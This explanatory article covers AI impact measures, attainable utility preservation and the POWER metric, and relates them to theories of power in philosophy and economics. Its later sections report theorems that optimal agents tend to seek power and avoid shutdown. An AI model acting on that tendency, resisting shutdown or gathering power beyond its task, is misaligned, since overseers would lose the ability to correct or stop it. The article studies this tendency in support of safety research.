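# Measuring an agent's power by the goals it could attain: auxiliary utility functions in impact measures

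## Side effects, goals and instrumental power

An impact measure assigns a number to how much an AI agent changes the world or its own abilities. Designers usually subtract this number from the agent's reward as a penalty, so that the agent does its task without disturbing everything around it. One family of impact measures uses auxiliary reward functions. A reward function (some papers write "utility function") assigns a number to states or actions and so represents a goal. An auxiliary reward function represents a goal that nobody asks the agent to pursue, and it is used only to test how well the agent could do if it had that goal. The idea took shape around 2018 and 2019 in research on reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns which actions bring the most reward.

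### A box, a vase and the rest of the room

Suppose designers reward a factory robot for moving a box from point A to point B, and a vase stands on the shortest route. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) discussed almost exactly this case in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and expected the robot to knock the vase over. The robot would not be malfunctioning, because breaking the vase doesn't change its reward and going around the vase would lengthen the route.

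The broken vase is a side effect, a change to the world that the task did not require and the designer did not want. Taking away some reward for breaking the vase solves that one problem, but Amodei and colleagues note that there may be "many different kinds of 'vase'". The robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) add scratched furniture and collisions with people, and call writing out all such constraints "labor-intensive and brittle". A designer who had thought of all of these might still miss Turner's example in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), in which a machine crossing a room kicks a credit card under a fridge.

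Brittleness is probably the worse of the two faults. A list covers only what somebody foresaw in one room, and the next room has different things in it. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) connects this with the frame problem, an old difficulty in classical AI of stating everything that each action leaves unchanged. People take for granted that moving a box does not repaint the walls or unlock the door, but a program that reasons from explicit statements needs to be given that information. A designer who tries to rule out side effects by listing them similarly needs an endless list of things that the robot should leave alone.

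Even a complete list of side effects would need a penalty for each entry, on the same scale as the task's reward. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) sorts side effects by severity, from negligible to safety-critical, and by whether the agent can avoid them. For example, a robot that pushes a box over a rug may dirty the rug. If there is no route around it, someone has to decide whether delivering the box is worth a dirty rug.

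A general remedy may be possible because side effects resemble each other across tasks. For example, a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. Amodei and colleagues also expected side effects to be bad on average, because the room as the robot found it partly reflects what people wanted. Their first sketch of an impact measure penalises the distance between the room's present state and its initial state. This penalty also gives the robot a reason to resist changes from any other source, including the people who work there. Comparing the room with how it would look if the robot had stood still removes that problem, but the result then depends on how the designers describe the room and measure distance. For instance, they could describe a spinning fan as constant or as always changing.

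Krakovna and colleagues instead start from the idea that side effects matter because people may want other tasks done in the same place afterwards. A broken vase rules out every later task that needs the vase, such as putting flowers in it. This view calls for tracking what the robot could still do in the room, which requires a more exact description of the robot.

### The robot as a Markov decision process

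The standard description is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, a transition function, a reward function and a discount factor.

A state, s, is a full description of the situation at one moment. If the factory floor has 20 cells, the state records which cell the robot occupies, which cell the box occupies and whether the vase is whole, so there are at most 20 × 19 × 2 = 760 states. The "Markov" in the name means that what happens next depends only on the current state and the chosen action. As the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* stresses, the state must therefore include everything about the past that still affects what happens next. If the vase broke an hour ago, the current state must show a broken vase.

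The robot's actions, written a, are moving up, down, left or right, and the no-op, written ∅, in which it does nothing. The no-op lets a designer compare an action with standing still. The transition function T gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. A push may always move the box on a dry floor, but other outcomes are less predictable. MIT's *Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of course notes, gives the example of an old machine that paints a clean object successfully with probability 0.8, misses it with probability 0.1 and covers it in rusty dust with probability 0.1.

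The reward function R gives 1 when the box reaches B, which ends the task, and 0 at all other times. R does not depend on the condition of the vase, meaning that any two states that differ only in that condition get the same reward.

The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the value of later rewards. A reward received at time t is multiplied by γ^t. The MIT course notes give two reasons for discounting. People prefer money now to the same amount next week, and 1 − γ can be interpreted as the chance that the process stops at any given step, so the agent may never receive a distant reward.

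One value is easy to work out by hand. Suppose the box needs 8 steps to reach B by the route through the vase. The reward of 1 loses a factor of γ at each step, so from the start it is worth γ^8. With γ = 0.9 that comes to 0.430. The route around the vase takes 10 steps and is worth γ^10, or 0.349. A robot that maximises discounted reward goes through the vase. Raising γ to 0.99 narrows the gap to 0.923 against 0.904 but does not change the order, and no γ strictly between 0 and 1 would change it. (Conventions differ by one step. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* leaves the first reward undiscounted, so that a reward k steps ahead is worth γ^(k−1); Krakovna and colleagues value a goal N steps away at γ^N, as above.)

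A policy, π, is a rule that picks an action in every state. Some policies collect more reward than others, and the optimal value V*(s) is the expected discounted reward of the best one, starting from state s:

V*(s) = the maximum over all π of E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

Here Rₜ is the reward at time t, and E is the average over any randomness. For the robot at its starting point, V*(s) = γ^8. The action value Q*(s,a) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a now and behaves optimally from then on.

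Q*(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ × (the average of V* over the states that a may lead to)

From the starting point, a first step along the short route leaves 7 steps to go, so its action value is γ × γ^7 = γ^8 = 0.430. The no-op leaves 8 steps to go, which gives γ × γ^8 = γ^9 = 0.387. A step in the wrong direction leaves 9, which gives γ × γ^9 = γ^10 = 0.349. V*(s) is the largest action value available in s.

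These definitions don't depend on the robot's actual goal. Anyone can write down another reward function, such as one that gives a reward of 1 when there are flowers in the vase, and calculate V* for it. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, call this value the agent's attainable utility for that goal. It is the best score the agent could achieve from its current state, and it can be high even for a goal the agent will never pursue.

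### What helps with most goals

Some things, such as money, are useful for almost any goal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. It cites the saying "money is power" and the opposite case of a physically restrained person, who has little power because most goals are harder to pursue in restraints. This kind of power is called instrumental power because it is valuable for what it helps to bring about.

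A factory robot has no use for money, but new wheels could help it in a similar way. The table gives the robot's attainable utility for three goals, with γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 on completion. The last column assumes that new wheels halve the number of steps needed.

| Goal | As things stand | Vase broken | Robot switched off for good | Faster wheels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box at point B (8 steps) | 0.430 | 0.430 | 0 | 0.656 |
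| Robot at the charging dock (6 steps) | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0 | 0.729 |
| Flowers in the vase (12 steps) | 0.282 | 0 | 0 | 0.531 |

Breaking the vase makes one goal unattainable and doesn't affect the other two. Switching the robot off makes all three unattainable, while faster wheels make all three easier to attain. Freedom of movement helps in the same way as faster wheels, because a robot locked in a cupboard can't attain any goal outside it. We can compare these effects without deciding which goal is the important one.

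This holds for most goals but not all. Turner said in an interview on the podcast AXRP that one can trivially construct a goal that rewards the agent for dying, and staying switched on doesn't help with that goal. Such goals are exceptions, and an agent's abilities to achieve different goals usually rise and fall together. If you die, Turner said, "you can't do either" of two things you might have wanted. *Conservative Agency* gives milder examples. Going hiking means that you can't reach the airport as quickly. Spilled paint interferes with every objective that involves a clean floor, and damage to a machine delays production of every kind of widget it made.

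The claim that power is useful for many goals is separate from the claim that agents will pursue it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom combined the two in his influential 2012 statement of the instrumental convergence thesis, which says that certain things raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals, and so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claims. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more sympathetic to the thesis and finds "something importantly right" in it, but it too needs a further condition to get from usefulness to behaviour, since its results are a better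 guide to what future agents will do if those agents get chances at absolute or near-absolute power.

The claim about usefulness is enough for measuring an agent's instrumental power, because the faster wheels increase what the robot could attain whether or not it would have sought them.

### A sample of goals in place of the right one

The robot's designers know that their reward function is probably incomplete, but they don't know what is missing. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues treat this as a game played in rounds. The designers supply a reward function, the agent acts on it, and the designers correct it for the next round after seeing what went wrong. Little is lost if the robot goes to the wrong place in round one, but if it wrecks an expensive machine, correcting the reward function won't bring the machine back. So the agent should stay able to serve the correct goal,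 which nobody has written down yet.

Nobody can list the right goals in advance, so the proposal is to take a sample of goals and assess how well the agent could do on each.

The proposal is attractive because the sample of goals need not contain the correct one. If the agent's abilities to achieve different goals rise and fall together, an action that badly damages its ability to achieve the unknown correct goal will usually also reduce its ability to achieve some of the sampled goals. Paint on the floor, for example, is bad for many goals besides the one the designers forgot.

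Researchers have used such samples in two main ways. Attainable utility preservation (AUP), the impact measure from *Conservative Agency*, penalises an action for changing the agent's attainable utilities compared with the no-op. POWER, from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, is a normalised average of attainable utility over a whole distribution of goals. The two uses reflect different concerns, and Turner treats limiting an agent's impact and understanding its tendency to seek power as separate problems. Smashing a vase lowers what the agent could attain, while acquiring more machines or getting out of reach of its off-switch raises it. Turner told AXRP that for an ambitious system with the whole world to act on, he would worry more about power than about vases.

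Two questions remain open, and answering one does not settle the other. The first is whether the sample of goals measures power well, which depends on which goals it includes, how many there are, how they are weighted and how far ahead the agent looks. The second is whether power is the right thing to measure, that is, whether an agent whose attainable utilities stay the same has also left alone the things people wanted it to leave alone.

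## Power as the ability to get whatever one might want

The idea that power is the ability to attain many different goals comes from older work in philosophy, political science and economics. From the 1950s onwards, political theorists tried to say when a person has power over some matter. Economists, mostly from the late 1970s, asked how much having a choice is worth to someone who doesn't yet know what she will want. Both groups ended up asking what a person would get if her wants were different.

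### If she wanted otherwise

In *Toward a theory of social power*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (1972) hoped to provide a framework for questions such as whether a "power elite" dominates a country. Suppose a town is deciding whether to build a bridge. In his analysis, Anna has power over that issue if two conditionals hold: the town would build the bridge if she wanted it to, and would not build it if she wanted the opposite.

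Both conditionals matter. If Anna wants the sun to rise tomorrow, it will rise, but it would also rise if she wanted it to stay down, so she has no power over the sunrise. Pablo Gilabert makes the same requirement in *A Broad Definition of Agential Power*, where agents have power over an outcome to the extent that they can voluntarily determine *whether* it occurs.

Anna's power hardly depends on what she actually wants. She can have power over the bridge without ever having thought about it. If she follows the Stoic advice and trains herself to want only what will happen anyway, all her wishes will come true, but she will have no more power than before, because the town would still ignore her if she wanted something else.

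Peter Morriss, in *Power* (1987), distinguished having an ability from exercising it. A strong swimmer has the ability to swim even while she sits on the beach. John Stuart Mill deplored the power that Victorian law gave him over his wife, and he could refuse to use it. Arash Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, points out that Mill still had this power, because he would have got his way if he had wanted to.

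Morriss also warned against confusing power with the resources that produce it, which he called the vehicle fallacy. Keith Dowding thinks this is no fallacy if we measure the resources relative to what other people have. For example, a thousand pounds gives a bidder little power at an auction where everyone else has a million. Morriss distinguished ability from "ableness". A swimmer in a desert still has the ability to swim, but she lacks the ableness because there is no water. A measure of power based on a person's present circumstances is a measure of ableness, so it can change even if the person doesn't.

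### Power over other people

*The Concept of Power* (1957), by the political scientist Robert Dahl, contains a narrower definition that covers only relations among people. Dahl imagined standing on a street corner and commanding every driver to keep to the right. The drivers would obey, but they would have kept to the right anyway, and most people would think him mentally ill if he claimed power over them. A policeman who sends the same traffic down a side street does have power, because the drivers do something they would not otherwise have done.

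Dahl measured the amount of A's power over B by a difference between two probabilities, which he called M, from the German *Macht*:

M = P(B does x, given that A does w) − P(B does x, given that A does not do w)

Dahl's example is a student, Jones, who has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl politely asks him to read it, the chance stays the same, so M is 0. If Dahl threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99 in 100, so M is 0.98.

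M can also be negative. Dahl describes a son who would otherwise stay at home but goes swimming whenever his father asks him to mow the lawn. M and Goldman's conditionals differ here, because M varies what A does and Goldman varies what A wants. Once the father notices the pattern, he may be able to get what he wants by asking for the opposite. Abizadeh describes a similar case, in which a master's attempts to treat his slave badly always turn out well for her. When the master realizes this and starts choosing the opposite of what he wants, he has power over how she fares.

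Dahl was pessimistic about putting all of a person's power on one scale. He could get ten students to attend a Friday afternoon examination, and the New Haven police could stop about half of the students who parked near his office from overstaying the time limit. Dahl saw no valid way to combine the kind of response, the number of people and the change in probability into one number that would show who had more power. Under the narrowest rule he considered, the range of A's power is greater than B's only if A can get every response that B can get and at least one more. Any broader comparison requires a judgement about which responses are comparable, and Dahl thought this judgement must come from the purpose of the research.

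Dahl and two colleagues met a further difficulty when they ranked 34 United States senators by their influence between 1946 and 1954. They had no record of what each senator did before a vote, so they used the vote itself instead. But a senator who always guesses correctly how the majority will vote and then joins it would rank at the top, even though the Senate has power over him. Dahl called such a senator a chameleon.

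### Power and luck

Brian Barry distinguishes power from luck. Steven Lukes and LaDawn Haglund quote his definitions in *Power and Luck* (2005). He defines luck as "the probability of getting what you want without trying", and decisiveness as how much trying raises that probability. An actor has more power if she is decisive across a wider range of unfavourable preferences among other people. On this view, if Mexico's interests match those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, that makes Mexico luckier than Costa Rica but not more powerful.

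A small committee shows how the quantities differ. Suppose Anna, who wants the bridge, sits on a committee with two colleagues, and the town builds it if at least two members vote for it. If she stays at home, she gets the bridge only when both colleagues favour it. If she votes, she also gets it when exactly one does.

| | Each colleague favours the bridge with probability 0.5 | Each colleague favours the bridge with probability 0.9 |
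|---|---|---|
| Luck | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Decisiveness | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Chance of the bridge if Anna votes | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Combinations of colleagues' views in which her vote decides | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

Anna gets what she wants far more often with friendlier colleagues, but her vote makes less difference. Her power in Barry's sense stays the same, because it doesn't depend on how likely each combination of views is. Someone who recorded only how often Anna got her way would conclude that she had become more powerful.

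Goldman's analysis can detect this luck. If both colleagues favour the bridge and Anna changes her mind, the town still builds it, so she has no power over the issue. However, this result depends on what her colleagues happen to think today, because if they disagree with each other, she has complete power over it. Goldman varies Anna's wants and Barry varies everyone else's, and a full account of her position probably needs both.

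Dowding, in the spirit of Barry, defined power as the probability of getting what you want if you act, across all possible worlds that differ from ours only in other people's preferences. Taken literally, this definition still counts some luck as power. If the four combinations of views count equally, Anna scores 0.75, but a bystander who has no vote and hopes that two such colleagues will agree on a bridge still scores 0.25. To measure Anna's contribution, we have to subtract what would have happened without her, as Barry and Dahl do.

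The harder dispute is over people who regularly get what they want without doing anything. Dowding calls them systematically lucky, and his main example is capitalists in democracies. Governments that face elections avoid moving to a socialist economy, so capitalists don't need to intervene. Lukes and Haglund object that capitalists constrain politicians just by carrying on their normal business, since a government's electoral prospects depend heavily on it. They also argue that chance can't explain a persistent match between interests and outcomes, and that some countries, such as those in Scandinavia, have made different political choices about how much power capital should have.

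Abizadeh's counterexample is a mafia godfather whose henchmen anticipate his wishes and carry them out without a word from him. In Barry's terms the godfather is lucky, since he gets what he wants without trying. Abizadeh thinks the godfather is very powerful, because the core of power is the capacity to get what one might want, whether or not one has to act. Goldman's conditionals, taken at face value, support this. If the godfather wanted a rival spared instead of killed, the henchmen would spare him. Anna's colleagues, however, would not change their votes if she wanted a different result.

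This seems a better dividing line than whether the person makes an effort. It also turns the argument about capitalists into the factual question of whether policy would change if businesses wanted something different. But Dowding's emphasis on other people's preferences remains useful, because the godfather's position may be fragile. If the henchmen turned against him and he had no way to respond, he would have had power only while they were loyal.

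### What a menu is worth

These definitions apply to one issue at a time. Economists instead compared whole menus, or "opportunity sets", from which a person will later choose one item. If she already knows her tastes, a menu is worth as much as its best item, so merging two menus gives her nothing better than the better of the two. David Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who prefer the merged menu to either of its parts. He showed that, under certain conditions, they choose as if they were uncertain about their future tastes.

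In his formula, the value of a menu A is a sum over possible future tastes s, where U(x,s) is the utility of item x under taste s:

V(A) = the sum over all s of [the maximum over x in A of U(x,s)]

Suppose a diner must choose a restaurant today for a meal tomorrow, when she may or may not be hungry. The rows for single dishes list her utilities. For each taste she might have, we take the utility of the best item on the menu, and then we add up these utilities.

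| Menu | Best dish if hungry | Best dish if not hungry | Value of menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steak | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Fish | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Salad | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Steak, fish | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Steak, salad | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Fish, salad | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Steak, fish, salad | 6 | 5 | 11 |

Fish is the best dish if the menu has only one, but it adds nothing to a menu that already has steak and salad, because one of those is better under each taste. This fits one of Kreps's conditions, which is that if fish adds nothing to a menu, it still adds nothing when more dishes are added. His other condition is that a menu is at least as good as any menu made up of only some of its dishes.

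AI researchers measure an agent's power using average attainable utility, which has the same mathematical form but with possible goals in place of possible tastes.

Kreps's sum measures how good a menu is for an uncertain chooser, which is not quite the same as how much control she has. Suppose another restaurant serves only one dish, a feast with a utility of 10 whether or not she is hungry. That menu has a value of 20, which is higher than the value of the full menu of three dishes, but it leaves her nothing to decide, so Barry would call her lucky.

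### Counting the options

Economists who wanted to measure freedom of choice itself therefore looked for rules that don't rank a menu higher just because one dish on it is excellent. Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, started from three axioms. All menus with a single item offer the same freedom. A menu of two items offers more freedom than either item alone. Adding the same new item to two menus doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

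Together, these harmless-looking axioms imply that menus must be ranked by how many items they contain. With four items a, b, c and d, the menus {a} and {c} tie, so adding b to both shows that {a,b} and {b,c} tie. Likewise, {b} and {d} tie, so adding c to both shows that {b,c} and {c,d} tie. So {a,b} ties with {c,d}, although they share no items. And since {b,c} beats {b}, adding a to both shows that {a,b,c} beats {a,b}. Repeating these steps for larger menus shows that only the number of items matters, a result that Pattanaik and Xu themselves call "naive".

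The best-known objection concerns near-duplicates. By the axiom about single items, a traveller who can only take the train is as free as one who can only take a blue car. If both can also take a red car, the axiom about adding items implies that they remain equally free, even though one has a train and a car and the other has two cars that differ only in colour. Giving the second traveller a green car as well would then make that traveller freer than the first. Kreps's formula avoids this problem because a near-duplicate hardly changes the best utility available under any taste.

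Amartya Sen objected that counting also ignores quality. A choice among three dreadful things seems to offer less freedom than a choice among three splendid ones. He argued that we can't judge how much freedom a menu gives without asking what people value or have reason to value. The options a person doesn't choose still matter. Someone who fasts eats as little as someone who starves, but the person who fasts could have eaten. Sen called the range of lives open to a person their "capability", and Dowding argues that capabilities in this sense reduce to individual power.

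*On Preference and Freedom* (Pattanaik and Xu, 1998) brought preferences back into the measure. It counts only the items that would be best on the menu under at least one preference that a reasonable person might have. If the diner's two tastes are the only reasonable ones, fish no longer counts on the full menu. The rule can still count near-duplicates in full, because it ignores how strong a preference is. If one reasonable person slightly prefers a blue car and another slightly prefers a red one, both cars count in full.

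### When possible preferences disagree

James Foster's notion of effective freedom compares menus without counting. One menu offers at least as much effective freedom as another if, under every admissible preference, its best item is at least as good as the other's best item. This rule needs no weights or common scale for the preferences, so when it does rank two menus, the ranking is hard to dispute.

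Foster's rule often can't rank two menus. The seven menus in the table form 21 pairs, and the rule ranks 15 of them. It can't rank steak alone against fish alone, for example, because steak is better if the diner is hungry and fish is better if she isn't. Of the 15 ranked pairs, 12 just compare a menu with part of itself. The other 3 rankings hold only because neither of the diner's possible tastes puts fish first, so they disappear if we add a third taste that does.

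The same thing happens whenever each item could turn out to be the favourite. If one menu lacks an item that the other has, a person whose favourite is that item will prefer the other menu. So one menu can rank above another only if it contains everything on the other, which is the menu version of Dahl's narrowest rule. With ten items there are 1,023 possible menus and 522,753 pairs of menus, and the rule ranks about 11% of the pairs. Adding more criteria doesn't necessarily help. Walter Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu (1994), in *Ranking Opportunity Sets*, judged menus by both a person's preferences and freedom of choice, and the rankings they characterised were also quasi-orderings, which may leave some pairs unranked.

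Kreps's sum ranks every pair by trading one taste off against another. In the table, fish alone beats steak alone by 8 to 7, but if we double all the utilities for the hungry taste, steak wins by 13 to 12. Such reweighting can't change the comparisons on which all tastes agree, but it can change the rest.

We may not be able to infer the right weights from the diner's behaviour. Suppose she has a one in two chance of being hungry and would then value steak at 12, which contributes 6 to the sum. A one in four chance and a value of 24 also contribute 6. If the values of the other dishes change in proportion, she will choose the same menus in both cases. Philipp Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, notes that standard representations can't separate tastes from beliefs about how likely they are. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique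 Subjective State Space*, had already shown that a richer set of choices can identify which future preferences a person considers possible. To infer the beliefs as well, Sadowski lets choices between menus depend on objective states of the world, which an observer can see, unlike the diner's tastes.

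## Turning many possible goals into one measure of power

To say that one situation gives an agent more power than another, we have to combine the attainable utilities in each situation, like those for the robot and its three goals, into one number. *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), the first version of *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, averages them over a distribution of goals. Turner told AXRP that he began this work to find out why AUP helped at all. AUP's penalty used random goals, and he had no formal explanation of why an agent's ability to achieve them should be related to the side effects people care about.

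### Average optimal value

Suppose an agent can go only to state A from state L, but can go to B, C or D from state J. All four destinations are final states, so an agent that enters one stays there and collects its reward at every later step. Each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly at random between 0 and 1. Drawing a reward for every state produces one reward function, R.

The average optimal value of a state s is the agent's attainable utility there, averaged over all these reward functions:

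V*avg(s,γ) = E[V*(s,γ)], where the average E is over the choice of R

This average has the same form as Kreps's sum. Turner and colleagues interpret it with the example of a robot that periodically receives a new task from a known distribution. If the robot has plenty of time between tasks, it should spend that time moving to the state with the highest average optimal value.

At L, the agent collects R(L) now and R(A) at every later step. The later steps have a total weight of γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1−γ), which is 9 when γ = 0.9. Both rewards average 0.5, so the average optimal value is 0.5 + 9 × 0.5 = 5. At J, the agent can choose among three final states. The best of the three has an average reward of 0.75, so the average optimal value is 0.5 + 9 × 0.75 = 7.25.

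### From the average to POWER

Turner and colleagues found two faults in this average. One is that it includes the reward of the present state, which the agent can't control because it is already there. This doesn't matter when all states have the same average reward. But if every reward function gave L a reward of 5, the average optimal value of L would rise to 9.5 and exceed that of J, even though the agent at L could still go only to A.

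The other fault is that the size of the average depends on the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the values for L and J are 50 and 74.75 instead of 5 and 7.25, and they grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

POWER corrects both faults:

POWER(s,γ) = (1−γ)/γ × E[V*(s,γ) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) removes the present reward. Everything left over arrives at least one step later, so it has at least one factor of γ, and dividing by γ takes that factor out. The remaining weights are 1, γ, γ² and so on, which add up to 1/(1−γ). Multiplying by 1−γ makes them add up to 1. POWER is therefore a weighted average of the reward per step, from the next step onwards, that an agent could expect if it learned its goal now and then acted perfectly. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does POWER. (For γ = 0 and γ = 1, where the formula itself breaks down, Turner and colleagues use the limits.)

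For L, V* − R(L) equals γ/(1−γ) × R(A). The factor in front of the expectation cancels γ/(1−γ), so L's POWER is the expected value of R(A), which is 1/2 whatever the value of γ. The same cancellation makes J's POWER the expected value of the largest of R(B), R(C) and R(D), which is 3/4.

The 3/4 comes from a general pattern. The best of n independent rewards is below x only if all n of them are below x, which happens with probability xⁿ. The expected value of the best reward is the integral of 1 − xⁿ from 0 to 1:

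E[best of n] = 1 − 1/(n+1) = n/(n+1)

One final state gives 1/2, two give 2/3, three give 3/4 and ten give 10/11. Each extra state adds less than the one before. The fourth adds 0.05 and the hundredth about 0.0001. These exact values hold only for uniform rewards. Because the rewards are independent, near-duplicates count in full here, as the red and blue cars did under Pattanaik and Xu's counting rule.

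L scores 1/2 even though the agent there has no choice. Turner and colleagues prove that this is the lowest possible score. If an agent has only one possible future, its POWER is the average reward of a state. In the robot's table, switching it off made every attainable utility 0, because all three goals required the robot to do something. Here "off" is a state like any other, and some reward functions assign it a high reward, so in Barry's terms the 1/2 is luck. Subtracting R(s) removes the luck of the present state but leaves the luck of later ones. When all states have the same reward distribution, this remaining luck is the same everywhere, so J scores 1/4 more than L entirely because the agent there has a choice.

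POWER is defined for states, but it can also be used to compare actions. One action seeks POWER compared with another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER. In a blog post explaining the theory, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner imagines a clown who steals millions of dollars from organized crime and then burns the money. The clown gained POWER by taking the money and lost it by burning the money, so we can judge each action without deciding whether he was seeking power overall.

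### Short and long horizons

The discount factor cancelled out for L and J because the agent goes straight to a final state. In general, POWER depends on the discount factor, which is how much weight the agent gives to later rewards. This weight is a preference about time, so it is separate from how far ahead the agent can plan.

We can see the effect by adding three more states. From K, the agent can choose between two final states immediately. From W, it must first go to J, where it can choose among three final states. From Q, it can choose among three intermediate states, all of which lead to the same final state.

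| State | What the agent can do | POWER | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | Go to the only final state | 1/2 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| K | Choose between two final states | 2/3 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| J | Choose among three final states | 3/4 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| W | Go to J, then choose | 1/2 + γ/4 | 0.525 | 0.625 | 0.725 |
| Q | Choose among three passing states, then go to one final state | 3/4 − γ/4 | 0.725 | 0.625 | 0.525 |

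The comparison between K and W comes from Turner and colleagues. K has more POWER than W if γ is below 2/3, and less if γ is above 2/3. An agent that cares mostly about the next step does better with two options now than with three options later.

In a more familiar example from Turner's blog post, two roommates disagree about where to eat ice cream today and where to move next year. If they split the decisions, the one who chooses the ice cream shop gains short-term POWER and the one who chooses the new home gains long-term POWER.

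In *Summary of the sequence*, Harris computed POWER for agents in grid mazes, using the same kind of uniform random rewards. For a short-sighted agent, POWER was highest at junctions, lower in corridors and lowest at dead ends, and it was about the same at every junction. For a far-sighted agent, POWER was concentrated near the centre of the maze. Harris compares two junctions with the same number of immediate moves. From the more central one, the agent can reach any cell within 7 steps, but from the other it may need at least 10 steps to reach the best cell.

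At Q, POWER decreases as the planning horizon grows, which contradicts Harris's further claim that it always increases. The optimal value V* does increase with γ when rewards are positive, but POWER rescales that value, and the rescaled value falls at Q because the agent's choice affects only one step of an increasingly important future.

As γ approaches 1, the differences in POWER between cells in a maze also become small in absolute terms. If an agent can move from either of two states to the other in one step, their POWER differs by at most (1−γ)/γ, according to Turner and colleagues. This bound is 0.111 for γ = 0.9 and 0.010 for γ = 0.99. In the limit, all cells have the same POWER if the agent can always turn back. So a designer who sets γ very close to 1 mainly measures changes that the agent can't undo.

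Breaking the vase is such a change, but it may still have little effect on the robot's POWER. Suppose, for simplicity, that the factory robot can reach all 760 of its states while the vase is whole, and only the 380 with a broken vase afterwards. With independent uniform rewards and γ close to 1, its POWER falls from 760/761 to 380/381, or from 0.9987 to 0.9974. Switching the robot off for good would reduce its POWER to 0.5. POWER correctly falls in both cases, but by only 0.0013 when the robot loses access to half of its states.

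### Why most goals favour keeping options open

Suppose the agent now starts in a state S and must go to L or J, with no way back. J has more POWER, but which way the agent should go depends on its goal. If A has the highest reward, a far-sighted agent should go to L.

We can count how often this happens without assuming any distribution of rewards. A reward function that gives A 0.9, B 0.6, C 0.3 and D 0.1 favours L. Swapping A's reward with that of B, C or D produces a reward function that favours J. Of the 24 ways to assign these four rewards to the four final states, 6 give the highest reward to A and 18 give it to B, C or D. The same is true for any four different rewards.

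A reward function's orbit is the set of all its rearranged versions. Turner and colleagues use orbits to define "most". A statement such as "J is better than L" holds for most reward functions if, in every orbit, it is true at least as often as its opposite. This is weaker than the everyday meaning of "most" because it allows ties, but the theorems also give conditions under which the opposite statement does not hold for most reward functions.

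Their main result is that optimal policies tend to keep options open. Suppose everything the agent could do after one action has a counterpart after a second action, and the second action also offers something extra. Then the second action is optimal for most reward functions, and it also leads to more POWER. Turner's example on AXRP is a shopper who can either ask a friend for a lift or tell the friend to get out of his life. After insulting the friend, he can still do most of what he could have done otherwise, but he can no longer get the lift.

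This result holds for every discount factor, although the tendency may be weak when the agent is short-sighted. With uniformly distributed rewards, going to J is optimal for about half of reward functions when γ is near 0, for 67.5% when γ = 0.5 and for 74.9% when γ = 0.9.

Another theorem applies to agents that maximise their average reward per step over an unlimited time. This average depends only on the state in which the agent ends up, or the cycle of states that it repeats forever. If one set of these endings contains a copy of another set, agents tend to end up in the larger set. Turner and colleagues apply an early version of this theorem to a textbook grid with 11 states, where the agent can stay in any state forever. If any one of these states represents shutdown, avoiding shutdown is optimal for 10/11 of reward functions.

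In a blog post, Turner examines a late position in tic-tac-toe in which five of the six possible moves end the game. The sixth keeps the game going and leaves five further outcomes open. If the agent cares enough about the future, that move is optimal for 50% of goals, and each of the others is optimal for 10%.

### What the theorems require

The theorems assume that the environment has finitely many states and that the agent fully observes the state and acts optimally. The environment must also be symmetric, so that the options after one action match some of the options after the other.

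On AXRP, Turner called this symmetry condition "pretty delicate", at least for the theorem that covers every discount factor. The theorem doesn't apply if the two parts of the environment are almost but not exactly alike. He suspected that some weaker version of the conclusion would still hold if one transition probability changed by 0.0001, but he had not proved this.

How the states are described also matters. In the video game Pac-Man, a ghost can kill the player early, or the player can survive and reach later levels. If the final screen shows the finished board, there are many possible final screens. Dying now leads to only one of them, so most reward functions make it optimal to stay alive. But if every game ends on the same blank "game over" screen, agents that care only about their average reward over unlimited time need not prefer survival. Turner accepted in the interview that such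 agents are a bad model of this case, and suggested a discount factor slightly below 1 instead.

The opposite problem arises if the description is too detailed. Suppose the state includes a record of every button the player presses, and the record keeps growing after Pac-Man dies. A dead player can then produce as many different records as a live one. If each record has its own independent reward, dying does not reduce the player's POWER. We would have to decide which differences between states are worth counting before we could use the theorems to learn anything useful about survival.

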